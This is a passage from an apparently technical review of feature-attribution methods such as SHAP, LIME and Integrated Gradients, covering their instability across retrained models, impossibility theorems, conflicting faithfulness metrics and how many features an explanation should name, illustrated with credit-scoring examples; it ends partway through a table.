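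The models behind the 35.4 percent figure agreed only on the class. Predicted risks of 55 and 95 percent could both count as high, and there is no reason for explanations of such different scores to match. The study also used Tree SHAP for the trees and Kernel SHAP for the logistic regression, so differences in value function or output scale may explain part of the gap between model types.

Thackshanaramana concludes that retraining explains none of that gap, because two XGBoost models trained on the same records with different seeds had a correlation of 1.000. But the main study used default settings, under which XGBoost uses every row and column for every tree. Caraker and colleagues found that the seed then has no effect and XGBoost produces identical rankings each time. If the control experiment kept those defaults, it compared two identical models. Neural networks, whose training does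 depend on the seed, had an average correlation of 0.552 with one another, barely above the 0.525 between linear and tree models in the same experiment.

### Why no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete

Caraker and colleagues prove that some of this variation is unavoidable. They consider rankings of features by average importance over a data set, usually the average absolute SHAP value, and define three properties:

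- A ranking is **faithful** to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first a larger attribution.
- It is **stable** if it stays the same for every retrained model.
- It is **complete** if it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

"Complete" here is unrelated to the completeness property that requires attributions to add up. SHAP values have that property for every model, and the theorem still applies to them.

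The theorem assumes that for two correlated features, *j* and *k*, some model gives *j* the larger attribution and some other model gives it to *k*. No ranking can then have all three properties:

1. A complete ranking must put one of the two first. Suppose it is *j*.
2. If the ranking is stable, *j* also comes first for the model that gives *k* the larger attribution.
3. If the ranking is faithful to that model, *k* must come first, which is a contradiction.

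The argument is the same if the ranking puts *k* first. Caraker and colleagues also proved the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

The theorem follows almost directly from its assumption. A single model with the reverse order would be enough, so the theorem does not show that flips are common. Showing that requires a further argument from symmetry. If two features play interchangeable roles in the data and the training procedure treats them alike, each is equally likely to rank higher, so two retrained models disagree half the time. In the breast-cancer data, the largest perimeter and the largest area of the cell nuclei had a correlation of 0.98, and their order flipped in 48 percent of comparisons.

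Correlation between two features is not enough by itself to make their importance ranking unstable. In a set of 32,581 loans, borrowers' age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their ranking never changed because age was about three times as important. Switching to conditional SHAP doesn't prevent unstable rankings when two correlated features have equal causal effects and symmetric positions in the causal diagram.

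The paper's predictions of how far one feature will dominate are less certain than the theorem. Lean confirms that they follow from additional axioms about boosted trees, but not that real trees satisfy those axioms. At a correlation of 0.9, the basic formula, 1/(1 − ρ²), implies that the dominant feature gets 5.3 times as many splits as another in its group. In experiments, the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth.

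### How common is the instability?

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each of 77 public data sets. They counted a data set as unstable if it had at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 whose order differed from the majority order in more than 10 percent of the models. By this test, 52 of the 77 data sets (68 percent) were unstable. The share was 35 percent for data sets with fewer than 20 features and 93 percent for the rest.

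The survey counts a data set as unstable if it has even one unstable pair of features, and a data set with 100 features has 4,950 pairs, many of which may be unimportant. The survey therefore doesn't support the paper's opening claim that the *most important* feature changes in 68 percent of data sets. The survey also used benchmark collections, and companies that remove redundant features before training may see less instability.

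### Averaging over retrained models

The repair that Caraker and colleagues propose gives up on ranking every pair. They train *M* models with different seeds, compute each feature's importance in each model, and average over the models. They call this DASH. To check whether two features are distinguishable, they calculate

*Z* = |average difference in importance| / (*s*/√*M*),

where *s* is the standard deviation of the difference across models. If *Z* is below 1.96, the features count as tied. Some rule of this kind is essential, because the averages of two interchangeable features will almost never be exactly equal, and ranking them would still be a coin flip.

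Caraker and colleagues generally recommend averaging over at least 25 models. Keeping the chance of ranking two features in the wrong order at 5 percent takes about 2.71(σ/Δ)² models, where Δ is the true difference in their importance and σ is the standard deviation of that difference across models. If Δ is 0.35σ, 23 models are enough. For perimeter and area in the breast-cancer data, Δ is only about 0.15σ, which requires 120. With 25 models, that pair still flipped 29.8 percent of the time. The reported rate with 50 models is necessarily zero, because the experiment had only 50 models in total and every average of 50 used the same ones.

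The full DASH procedure trains 200 models with varied settings, discards the less accurate ones and averages up to 30 that use different features. Caraker and colleagues found that simple retraining with new seeds does about as well on artificial data, where both methods raised the rank correlation between repeated runs from 0.958 to about 0.977 when features had a correlation of 0.9. On the breast-cancer data, the rank correlation was 0.376 for a single tuned model, 0.862 for simple retraining and 0.925 for full DASH. Averaging does little to reduce variation from the data sample, which made up 74 percent of the remaining variation in their artificial test.

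The average also doesn't describe any model that anyone uses. If a lender's model relies on income and ignores the debt ratio, a report that the two are tied in importance is wrong about that model, even if it is right about the typical retrained model.

### From averages to single predictions

The three-step proof also works for a single applicant if it uses that applicant's own attributions. If two models put the same person's features in opposite orders, no ranking of those features can be complete, stable and faithful to both models. The rate at which this happens does not automatically carry over to individual applicants.

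Caraker and colleagues argue that attributions for single predictions are, on average, at least as unstable as attributions averaged over a data set, because averaging smooths out variation. They assume that averaging leaves the gap between two features unchanged, but the gap can differ greatly from person to person. In a linear model, someone with an average income and a very high debt ratio gets almost no attribution for income, however often the two features swap places in the overall ranking. A *Z* test on average importance therefore cannot establish whether one person's explanation is stable.

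Direct evidence suggests that explanations of single predictions are often unstable. The comparisons by Thackshanaramana and in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* all concern single predictions. In a simulation by Caraker and colleagues with five correlated income features, the top reason for refusal for 43 percent of refused loan applicants depended on which of 25 models was used.

### A fault of the explanation or a fact about the models?

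Sampling noise is an error in estimating the attributions of one fixed model, so it is a fault of the explanation. Attributions can also vary because the models themselves differ, and Caraker and colleagues concede that an attribution crediting only one of two correlated features is legitimate if the model uses only that feature.

*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) presents a principle it calls model relativism. If two linear models make similar predictions but weight their features differently, a test of explanation quality should not favor the same explanation for both, because that would hide a real difference between them. By this standard, a method that gave every retrained model the same attributions would be defective.

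*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accepts that the variation is real but argues that it limits what any explanation can offer, since even a perfectly faithful one describes "one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set". It proposes fixing a list of concepts before training and making every model express its output through them. Different runs can still give those concepts different weights.

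Whether the variation matters depends on what someone infers from the explanation. If one model relies on income and the next relies on the debt ratio, it is still true that the first relied on income, but that doesn't show that income is the best predictor of default. A developer looking for errors in a deployed model should use that model's own attributions, while a medical researcher looking for risk factors should retrain the model several times before trusting a ranking. An applicant who asks why a lender refused a loan may want to know both what the model used and whether an equally accurate model would have given a different reason.

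## Can anyone tell which explanation is right?

Knowing a model's whole formula does not settle how much each feature contributed. For the invented credit score *a*·*b*² + 0.1*a*, where *a* is income and *b* is the repayment record, Shapley values rank income first and Integrated Gradients ranks the repayment record first. The formula does not show which ranking is right. A conclusion drawn from an attribution, such as "using less of this credit limit would lower the risk score", is easier to check because it can be tested against the model's outputs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that complete and linear methods cannot, in general, support conclusions of this kind.

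### Two models with the same attribution

Suppose an applicant uses 50 percent of a credit limit, and the baseline is a person who uses 100 percent. Two models give these risk scores, with straight lines between the points:

| Credit limit in use | 40% | 50% (applicant) | 60% | 100% (baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Model B | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Cutting use from 50 to 40 percent would lower the applicant's risk score under model A and raise it under model B. But each model gives the applicant the same score as the baseline, so any complete method must give this feature an attribution of zero in both cases. Someone who sees only the zero can't tell which way the score would move. If the models had other features whose effects added to this one, linearity would still require an attribution of zero for this feature.

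The theorem covers any rule for guessing a model's behavior from its attribution. Say that the rule has to decide whether the score rises or falls with the feature near the input. Its specificity is the lowest probability, over all the rising models, that it correctly answers "rising". Its sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all the falling models, that it correctly answers "falling". For every complete and linear method,

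specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

In the example, a rule that outputs "rising" with probability *p* when the attribution is zero is right about model A with probability *p* and about model B with probability 1 − *p*. A coin flip that ignores the attribution is right about each model with probability 0.5, so it does equally well on average.

The proof assumes that the feature can take a continuous range of values around the input, and that the baseline has some weight outside the range the user is asking about. Here the range is 40 to 60 percent and the baseline is at 100. The proof also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave in either way near the input and follow straight lines elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition, but linear models don't, because a linear model has the same slope everywhere and the attribution reveals it.

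Bilodeau and colleagues construct the two models by fixing their behavior near the input, then tilting the line outside that range until the attribution reaches any chosen value. Tilting can also give different attributions to models that behave alike near the input. If model A's score fell to 0 instead of 5 at 100 percent, its attribution would rise from 0 to 5, even though its scores between 40 and 60 percent would stay the same.

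Integrated Gradients and marginal SHAP both satisfy completeness and linearity, so the theorem doesn't show that the two properties conflict. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but do not prove one. Their theorem is more damaging than the no-free-lunch theorem of Han and colleagues, because it shows that an explanation can fail right around the input, whereas the neighbourhood where Han and colleagues show it must fail may be far from the input. The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient ignores the baseline. Over a small enough range, the gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature, though it can mislead over a wider range.

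The same reasoning casts doubt on the oncology study in which researchers read Shapley values near zero as "no effect". They wanted to know whether dropping an eligibility criterion would change a trial's hazard ratio, which compares the death rates of patients with and without the treatment. The proof doesn't strictly cover this case, because it requires a feature with a range of values, and a trial either applies a criterion or drops it. But the inference is unsafe for on/off features too. If dropping a criterion raised the hazard ratio when the other criteria were strict and lowered it when they were loose, the Shapley value could average out to zero. A direct way to measure the effect is to recalculate the hazard ratio without the criterion, keeping the other criteria that the trial would actually use.

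### Is this only a worst case?

Specificity and sensitivity depend on the least favorable models, and ordinary training might never produce a pair like A and B. Bilodeau and colleagues answer this objection with a calculation and an experiment.

The calculation uses simple models of the form *ax*ⁿ − *x*, where *n* is at least 2 and *a* is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At *x* = 1, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for between a quarter and a half of the models. For example, take *n* = 2 and *a* = 1, with a baseline in which *x* averages 0 and *x*² averages 0.75. The slope is 2 − 1 = +1, but the attribution is 0 − (0.75 − 0) = −0.75. The proof assumes that the baseline averages zero, but the formal statement omits this condition, so the result applies to fewer cases than stated.

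They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular data sets, including one on credit approval, and three image data sets. They took 20 test examples per data set and moved one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range in each direction. They checked whether attributions could predict whether raising the feature gave a higher output than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

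These results are good evidence that the problem occurs in trained networks, but they don't show that LIME is generally a safer choice. The questions concerned small changes to the input, which favors methods based only on the model's behavior near that input. The version of LIME in the experiment was also closer to C-LIME than to the usual software.

Another objection is that Lundberg and Lee designed SHAP to divide up a difference in output, not to predict the effect of a change. For models A and B, zero is a correct attribution because the applicant and the baseline have the same score. The theorem therefore shows a problem with a common use of attributions, predicting the effects of changes, rather than with the attributions themselves. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who used SHAP or Integrated Gradients this way, to choose which features to adjust to make a model's outcomes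 fairer.

### Querying the model directly

Someone with a definite question can often answer it by changing the input and looking at the output. To find out whether a model is sensitive to a feature, Bilodeau and colleagues draw *n* random values of the feature within the range of interest and report an effect if any of them moves the output by more than a set amount. This procedure never gives a false alarm, and its probability of detecting a real effect is

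1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ,

where ε is the smallest change in output that counts, δ is the width of the range and *L* is the steepest slope the model can have. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and *L* = 1, each query has a 40 percent chance of finding the effect, so five queries find it 92 percent of the time.

The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that could act together. In an example from Bilodeau and colleagues, a watermark covers ten pixels of an image, and an auditor wants to know whether changing those pixels by 5 percent would move the output by more than 1 percent. Detecting such an effect more than 90 percent of the time takes about 20,000 queries. Testing the pixels one by one would take far fewer queries but could miss an effect that appears only when several change at once.

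Twenty thousand queries is not many for attribution software. In the tabular experiments above, Kernel SHAP combined 500 masks with 100 background records, or about 50,000 model evaluations per prediction. The greater limitation of direct querying is that auditors test only what they think to test. An auditor who has never noticed the watermark would not test it, while an attribution might at least draw attention to it.

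### Recourse and robustness

An applicant who wants a different decision needs recourse, a change that he or she could realistically make. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove that, for any reasonable measure of improvement, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method can be both recourse sensitive and robust. A method is recourse sensitive if its attribution points toward a sufficient improvement whenever the person could reach one. It is robust if small changes in the input never cause abrupt changes in the attribution. The result applies to every attribution method, whether or not it is complete and linear.

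The square function *f*(*x*) = *x*² is enough to show why. Suppose a person wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can move *x* by at most 2 in either direction:

- If *x* is above 0.75, only moving right works, so the attribution must be positive.
- If *x* is below −0.75, only moving left works, so it must be negative.
- If *x* is anywhere in between, moving either way works, so it must not be zero.

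An attribution that changes smoothly from negative to positive must equal zero at some point, and a person at that point gets no direction even though they could act. SmoothGrad's attribution for this function is 2*x*, so it fails at *x* = 0. A method that always points away from zero would give everyone good advice, but two almost identical people on either side of zero could receive opposite instructions.

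Fokkema and colleagues also tested methods on a program that accepts a profile picture only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. In one rejected picture, the two were equally bright on average. Darkening either would have helped, but the gradient methods gave every pixel a score of zero. When the researchers told LIME which pixels were the person and which were the background, it gave every pixel the same large positive score. SHAP gave every pixel a very small negative score. Changing the picture according to any of these scores would have left the contrast unchanged.

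The conflict in this theorem arises where the best direction switches, whereas the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies at any input. Fokkema and colleagues argue that recourse should take priority over robustness when the two conflict. They also suggest giving people all the directions that would work, so that the explanation doesn't have to switch suddenly. If the accepted inputs form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside it, then pointing to the nearest accepted input is both robust and recourse sensitive. Linear models satisfy this condition, but most neural networks probably don't.

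### Deletion, retraining and randomization tests

Many users have no single question in mind and want a general score for faithfulness. The most common approach is a deletion test, which removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the output falls. Its mirror image keeps only those features and measures how much of the output survives. The two versions, called comprehensiveness and sufficiency, can favor opposite explanations. Suppose a model estimates the probability that a short film review is positive:

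| Words the model sees | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| not bad, fun | 0.9 |
| bad, fun | 0.3 |
| not bad | 0.7 |
| not | 0.4 |
| fun | 0.9 |

One explanation ranks "not" as the most important word, and another ranks "fun" first. Deleting "not" lowers the prediction by 0.6, while deleting "fun" lowers it by only 0.2, so "not" does better on comprehensiveness, which measures how much the prediction depends on a word. Keeping only "fun" leaves the prediction at its original 0.9, while keeping only "not" reduces it to 0.4, so "fun" does better on sufficiency, which measures how well a word supports the prediction by itself.

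Shanklin and colleagues prove that, among these two measures and a third called infidelity, any two can rank explanations in opposite orders. Infidelity tests how well the attributions predict changes in the output. It changes the input by random amounts, multiplies each change by the feature's attribution, and compares the total with the real change in output. On the invented credit score, infidelity with small changes favors the plain gradient, which predicts their effects correctly. A deletion test of the top feature favors Shapley values, because removing income lowers the score more than removing the repayment record does.

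Deletion also produces inputs unlike the training data, such as photographs with grey holes. The model's output may fall because of that difference rather than because the missing pixels mattered. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review of the field, calls this a basic weakness of such tests. It describes Fake-CAM, an intentionally absurd attribution method for images that outscored leading methods on existing measures.

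Retraining tests avoid the problem by letting the model adapt. The best known is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It replaces the top features with uninformative values throughout the data, trains a new model and measures how much accuracy drops. But the new model is not the one that needed explaining. If a lender's model relies on income, and the debt-to-income ratio carries almost the same information, a retrained model can use the ratio instead without losing accuracy. ROAR would then give a correct explanation a poor score.

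This may be why Katakam found so little difference between methods when using ROAR on two real data sets, one on incomes and one on credit-card default. Averaged over removals of up to half the features, accuracy on the income data was between 78.8 and 80.1 percent for the five methods, compared with 81.5 percent with all features present. Integrated Gradients scored best on the income data and LIME on the credit data, both by tiny margins. Katakam concludes that all five methods find comparably important features. The result could equally mean that the data contain so many features that can substitute for one another that the test cannot separate good rankings from bad ones. Including a random ranking for comparison would have helped to decide between these readings.

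Randomization checks test only whether an explanation depends on what the model learned. A researcher scrambles the model's learned parameters and computes the explanation again. Some methods fail because their explanations hardly change, which is a strong reason not to use them. But if two methods both pass and disagree, the check can't show which is right.

### Models with known answers

Researchers can also build a model whose behavior they already know. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small neural networks by hand so that each performs one simple kind of reasoning, then compared the attributions from Captum's methods with the expected ones. The table gives the mean squared error for four of the tests, where zero is a perfect match.

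| What the network does | Integrated Gradients | Kernel SHAP | Shapley Value Sampling | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds weighted features | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Lets one feature change another's weight | 0.000 | 0.128 | 0.073 | 0.099 |
| Lets one feature cancel another | 0.175 | 0.470 | 0.055 | 0.179 |
| Requires all conditions to hold | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.010 | 0.064 |

Every method succeeds on the weighted sum, but no method is best in every case. Lee and colleagues suggest that Kernel SHAP and LIME struggle because they fit linear models to nonlinear behavior. This can't be the main reason for Kernel SHAP, because with enough masks it gives exact Shapley values for any model, and Shapley Value Sampling, which estimates the same values, did much better. A more likely cause is Captum's default of only 25 masks. If so, much of the error comes from a software setting and would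 disappear with more computing time.

The benchmark also exposed a fault in Captum, whose default version of DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9 on a test with irrelevant features. The error fell to zero when Lee and colleagues followed the procedure in the original DeepLIFT paper. In a comparison on real data, the fault would probably have looked like one more disagreement between methods.

Results on hand-built networks do not always carry over to trained ones. In the cancellation test, Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.175 on the hand-built network but 0.060 on a network that learned the task from data. Lee and colleagues suspect that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many units, so fewer slopes drop to zero. They also trained a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. In the more reliable version, Feature Ablation gave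 the trigger word all of the attribution, LIME gave it 37 percent and Integrated Gradients gave it 4 percent.

Katakam instead generated artificial tables from known formulas and trained ordinary networks on them. In the interaction task, 14 of the 20 features were pure noise.

| Method | Rank correlation with known answer, linear task | Rank correlation with known answer, interaction task | Attribution given to noise, interaction task |
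|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.23 | 63% |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.47 | 50% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.43 | 53% |

LIME drops from first of the three to last when the task includes interactions. It did only slightly better than spreading attribution evenly, which would put 70 percent on noise. However, the known answers come from the formula behind the data, not from the network. The networks classified every training example correctly but only 84 percent of new ones, so they had memorized random errors in the training labels, probably with help from the noise features. An explanation that gives those features some weight may therefore be right about the network. The known answers are also calculated by multiplying each feature's slope by its value or its distance from the average. This favors methods that do something similar, including the one Katakam proposes, which Katakam found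 had the highest rank correlation on all three tasks.

A benchmark can establish that a feature has no effect or that a program contains a bug, but not how to divide credit for an interaction between two features that both matter, because whoever sets the expected answers has to choose a rule for that first. Lee and colleagues calculated their expected attributions by setting features to a baseline, usually zero, so a method with a different baseline could score lower because it measures something different.

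### The measures disagree too

Tests of explanations on real models also disagree with each other. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compares measures for local explanations of tabular classifiers and finds that they don't agree on which explanations are faithful. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method ranked highest by one measure was often ranked lowest by another. Some measures also depended strongly on settings that their inventors had not documented. For images, the review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* found that rankings from ROAR and several deletion-style tests did not usually match.

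*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposes testing the measures themselves. Its criterion, diagnosticity, is the probability that a measure scores the more faithful of two explanations higher. Since nobody knows which of two real explanations is more faithful, the test in practice compares real explanations with random ones. According to *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), comprehensiveness and sufficiency had higher diagnosticity than the other measures. Passing this test is a useful minimum, but a measure that separates LIME from random explanations may still not show whether LIME or SHAP is better. The film review shows that even comprehensiveness and sufficiency can give opposite results.

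Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, add that measures based on altered inputs are partly circular. Such a measure specifies a set of altered inputs and a penalty for mismatches. An explanation method that minimizes the same penalty on the same inputs will score best by construction. LIME, SHAP and the plain gradient each minimize some version of the penalty, so the choice of measure can determine which method scores best.

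### Newer proposals

Rawal and colleagues propose a measure called AXE that uses only real records. To score an explanation, it finds the records most similar to the person, comparing only the few features the explanation ranks highest, and checks whether the model gave them the same prediction. If those features matter, people who share them should mostly get the same result. In ten tests with models altered to hide their reliance on a protected feature such as race, AXE always scored the true explanation above the false ones. A measure based on changing the important features failed three of the ten tests, and one based on changing the unimportant features failed seven.

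AXE also has limitations. Like conditional SHAP, it can favor a feature that the model never uses, such as the second of two identical credit-bureau records. It also ignores the signs of attributions. For one diabetes prediction, the AXE scores were 1.0 for SHAP, 0.8 for Integrated Gradients, 0.6 for LIME and 0.4 for the plain gradient. SHAP treated body mass index as evidence against diabetes and Integrated Gradients treated it as evidence for diabetes, but AXE cannot determine which is right. The comparison used only five similar records, so the difference between those two methods' scores is a single patient.

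Tan, in *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*, suggests that hiding part of an image should change the explanation most when it changes the prediction most. The test hides random parts of each image 5,000 times and correlates the changes in the explanation with the changes in the prediction. But it compares each explanation only with others from the same method, so reversing the sign of every attribution would leave the method's score unchanged.

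Another approach is to intervene inside the model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) takes 116 features from a language model's internal activity and compares each one's attribution with the effect of artificially strengthening it. The size of SHAP's attributions correlated with the size of the real effects at 0.26 to 0.28, but the correlation for direction was close to zero. In the linear version of the test, the classifier's plain weights did much better on direction, at 0.41. This may be because SHAP multiplies a weight by the feature's distance from its average, so the attribution's sign depends on whether the feature is above or below average as well as on the effect of increasing it. The correlation for size also weakened when the intervention covered the whole text instead of the last token, the position the attributions described.

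Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness measures test different claims, so better measurement will not make them agree. They rewrite eight of the measures in a common form that shows three choices: which altered inputs to compare, what response counts in the explanation's favor, and how to combine the results. An explanation is faithful if its claim about the model is accurate, but a list of feature scores does not specify the claim. It could mean that the prediction depends on the top features, that those features are enough to produce it, or that the scores predict the effects of changes. Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting several measures and their disagreements, which guards against selective reporting. But if the measures test different claims, an average of them has no clear meaning, and a user still has to decide which claim matters.

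As a test case, Shanklin and colleagues analyze a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for refusal notices. It names the factors with the largest Shapley values relative to an approved applicant. They show that this is equivalent to maximizing a particular faithfulness score, which is higher when the applicant's risk score tends to fall further as more of the named factors take the approved person's values. US rules require the stated reasons to describe accurately what the lender scored, so an explanation can't ignore the model. But the rules don't prescribe a single method for selecting the reasons. A lender could therefore try several measures and keep the one that favors the explanation it prefers, unless it has to commit to a measure before seeing the results.

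## How many features should an explanation name?

The word "sparsity" covers two separate problems in feature attribution. A sparse explanation gives weight to only a few features, so someone has to decide how many to name and which to leave out. A sparse input is mostly zeros, which is a problem because some methods can never give credit to a zero, even when it determined the prediction. Word counts are sparse because most words in the vocabulary are absent from a given document. One-hot categories are sparse because each occupation, for example, has its own column, which contains a 1 if the applicant has that occupation and a 0 otherwise.

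### Why LIME's lists are short and SHAP's are long

Ribeiro and colleagues limited the length of LIME's explanations because users cannot make sense of hundreds of contributing features, even if they can inspect every weight. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) suggests a ceiling of nine features. It attributes this ceiling to a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller, and also cites two user studies, from 2018 and 2019, in support of small explanations. Miller's paper is about how many items people can hold in short-term memory, so it is weak evidence about a list that users can reread.

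In its original form, LIME reaches a limit of *K* features in two steps:

1. Fit a lasso, a linear regression with a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute sizes. A heavy penalty sets every weight to zero. LIME relaxes it until *K* features have nonzero weights.
2. Drop the other features and fit the *K* weights again by least squares, because the penalty also shrinks the weights it keeps.

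LIME's own library now selects features differently by default. If an explanation will name up to six features, the library adds them to the model one at a time. For longer explanations, including the default of ten features, it fits a model to all the features and keeps those with the largest product of weight and value. The documentation for Captum's *Lime* lists a lasso with a penalty of 1.0 and no fixed number of features. This lasso keeps no features unless at least one has a covariance with the output that exceeds the penalty. The covariance between an on/off feature and a probability is at most 0.25, so an explanation of a predicted probability would be all zeros at that setting.

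SHAP has no step that limits the number of features. Lundberg and Lee show that the regression behind Kernel SHAP gives Shapley values only if the penalty for complexity is zero. In a linear model, marginal SHAP gives some credit to every feature the model uses, unless the applicant's value for that feature is exactly average.

### What a short list leaves out

Suppose a model without interactions has 12 on/off features. Their attributions are 0.20, 0.12, 0.11, 0.10, 0.09, and 0.04 for each of the other seven, for a total of 0.90.

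| Features named | Share of the total | Gap to the next feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 0.08 |
| 2 | 36% | 0.01 |
| 3 | 48% | 0.01 |
| 4 | 59% | 0.01 |
| 5 | 69% | 0.05 |
| 6 | 73% | 0 |

A list of four omits eight features that together contribute 0.37, almost twice as much as the top-ranked feature. It is also unstable, because the fifth feature would replace the fourth if its score rose by just over 0.01. Two nearly identical explanations could then share only three of their four features. A list of five is more stable, because the sixth feature would have to gain more than 0.05 to enter it. Any list of six to eleven requires an arbitrary choice among tied features.

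The seven small features may also measure related things. If each records late payments to a different lender, late payments together contribute 0.28, more than anything else, but a list of five features leaves them out.

When asked for four features, LIME refits the weights using only those four, so the scores differ from the top four in a full list of 12. For text, LIME creates each copy by randomly choosing how many words to keep and then which ones, so a copy that keeps one word tends to keep others too. The weights of the selected words therefore include part of the effect of the omitted ones. If every number of kept words from 0 to 12 is equally likely and all copies have equal weight, each of the four scores rises by about 0.06, and their total rises from 0.53 to 0.78.

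Kernel SHAP also redistributes credit when it drops features. With the SHAP library's default limit of ten features, it would drop two of the seven tied features. The scores must still add up to 0.90, so each of the ten remaining features gains 0.008.

### Identical and correlated features

Two columns may carry the same information, such as two credit bureaus' records of one missed payment. If a linear model gives them a combined weight of 0.20, its predictions are the same however that weight is split, so only the penalty can favor one split over another.

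| Weights | L1 penalty (sum of absolute sizes) | Squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 and 0 | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| 0.15 and 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.025 |
| 0.10 and 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.020 |

The lasso's L1 penalty is the same however the weight is split between the two columns, so the result depends on details such as the order of the columns. The squared penalty is lowest when the columns share the weight equally. This avoids an arbitrary choice, but it can push both columns off a shortened list. If each has a weight of 0.10 and two other features have weights of 0.12 and 0.11, a list of the top two features leaves out both columns, although their combined weight is the largest.

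*Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) calls this "vote splitting" and finds it in stability selection, which runs the lasso on many subsamples and counts how often it picks each feature. *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (2025) describes a case with two highly correlated, equally relevant features and a weaker third one. As the data grow, the lasso picks each of the two correlated features about half the time and the weaker one almost always.

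LIME is partly protected because it switches features on and off separately, so columns that match in the data need not match in the altered copies. But its selection can still vary by chance. *S-LIME* ran the lasso repeatedly on 1,000 simulated records with independent features and no noise. In about 20 percent of runs, the second and third features entered in the opposite order, so an explanation limited to two features would have named a different pair.

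When a lender uses the lasso to train the credit model itself, an explanation can't correct the lasso's arbitrary choice between two correlated features. Caraker and colleagues treat this as the extreme case of unstable attributions, because one feature can receive all the attribution.

### Brevity, faithfulness and stability in experiments

Longer lists of features usually describe a model better, but with diminishing returns. *φ-Table* (2025) approximated random forests with tables of three, five or seven features chosen by global SHAP importance. Longer tables usually gave a better approximation, and the largest improvement was often from three to five features. On two data sets, the extra features also made the individual coefficients harder to interpret.

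Extra features can make an approximation worse. *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (2026) measured how well simple models reproduced a more complex one, using a score (AUC) on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On one data set, decision trees scored 0.858 with about three features and 0.764 with about 20. The trees were tested on records not used to fit them, so the drop was probably due to overfitting. The paper's own method, FLEX, generally improved as it used more features, but it was tested on the same records used to fit it, so comparing it with the trees is unfair.

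Shorter lists tend to be more stable. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) studied models that predict students' answers from 12 features. In both of its data sets, the top three features in the global SHAP ranking were the same across different splits. The top five were the same in one data set but had an average overlap of 0.84 in the other.

However, a stable short list can hide a real change. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), sorting numerical features into three bins typically shifted about 5 percent of SHAP's total attribution. This reordered the middle of the ranking, but the top three features stayed in place. Someone who reads only the top three would avoid the noise but also miss any meaningful change further down.

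*ProfileXAI* (2025) found that LIME's explanations, which named four or five features, were more robust than SHAP's, which named about eight. On heart-disease data, LIME's instability score was below 0.7, while SHAP's was 1.7 to 2.0. LIME also had the lowest infidelity on that data, so its shorter explanations were not obviously less faithful to the model. But the methods differ in much more than length, so the comparison doesn't show that shorter lists caused LIME's better scores.

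### Smallest sufficient sets

Some methods do not fix a length in advance. They look for the smallest set of features that is enough to produce the prediction. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, distinguish three versions of "enough", according to what happens to the other features:

- **Baseline:** the prediction stays the same when the others take their baseline values.
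- **Robust:** it stays the same for every value the others can take within a given range.
- **Probabilistic:** it stays the same with at least a chosen probability when the others vary at random.

In the 12-feature example, suppose the baseline score is 0 and the model refuses anyone who scores above 0.50. The first four features are enough for a refusal, with a score of 0.53, and no set of three is. The first, second, third and fifth features are also enough, with 0.52, as are the second to fifth plus any three of the small ones, with 0.54. Each of these sets of seven omits the most important feature, yet removing any member would make the set insufficient.

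*Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) and *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) both distinguish between a minimal set of features, which contains nothing redundant, and a minimum-size set, which is the smallest possible. Two methods can return different minimal sets and both be correct.

The probabilistic version can shorten the list. If each remaining feature is on half the time, independently of the others, the first three features are enough in 98 percent of cases.

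Finding the smallest set is easy in this example because the effects add together. For neural networks in general, Bassan and colleagues prove that even approximating its size is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. *MiSS* (2026) adds that queries alone cannot verify the robust version for continuous inputs, because the other features can take infinitely many values. It uses the probabilistic version and assumes that adding a feature never makes a sufficient set insufficient. That assumption can fail if the added feature counts against the prediction.

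Bassan and colleagues also measured the trade-off on photographs from ImageNet. They compared three existing methods with their own, SST, which trains a network to output a sufficient set along with each prediction.

| Method | Share of the input kept | Sets that were enough under small changes to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| SIS | 0.15% | 77% |
| SST | 0.46% | 81% |
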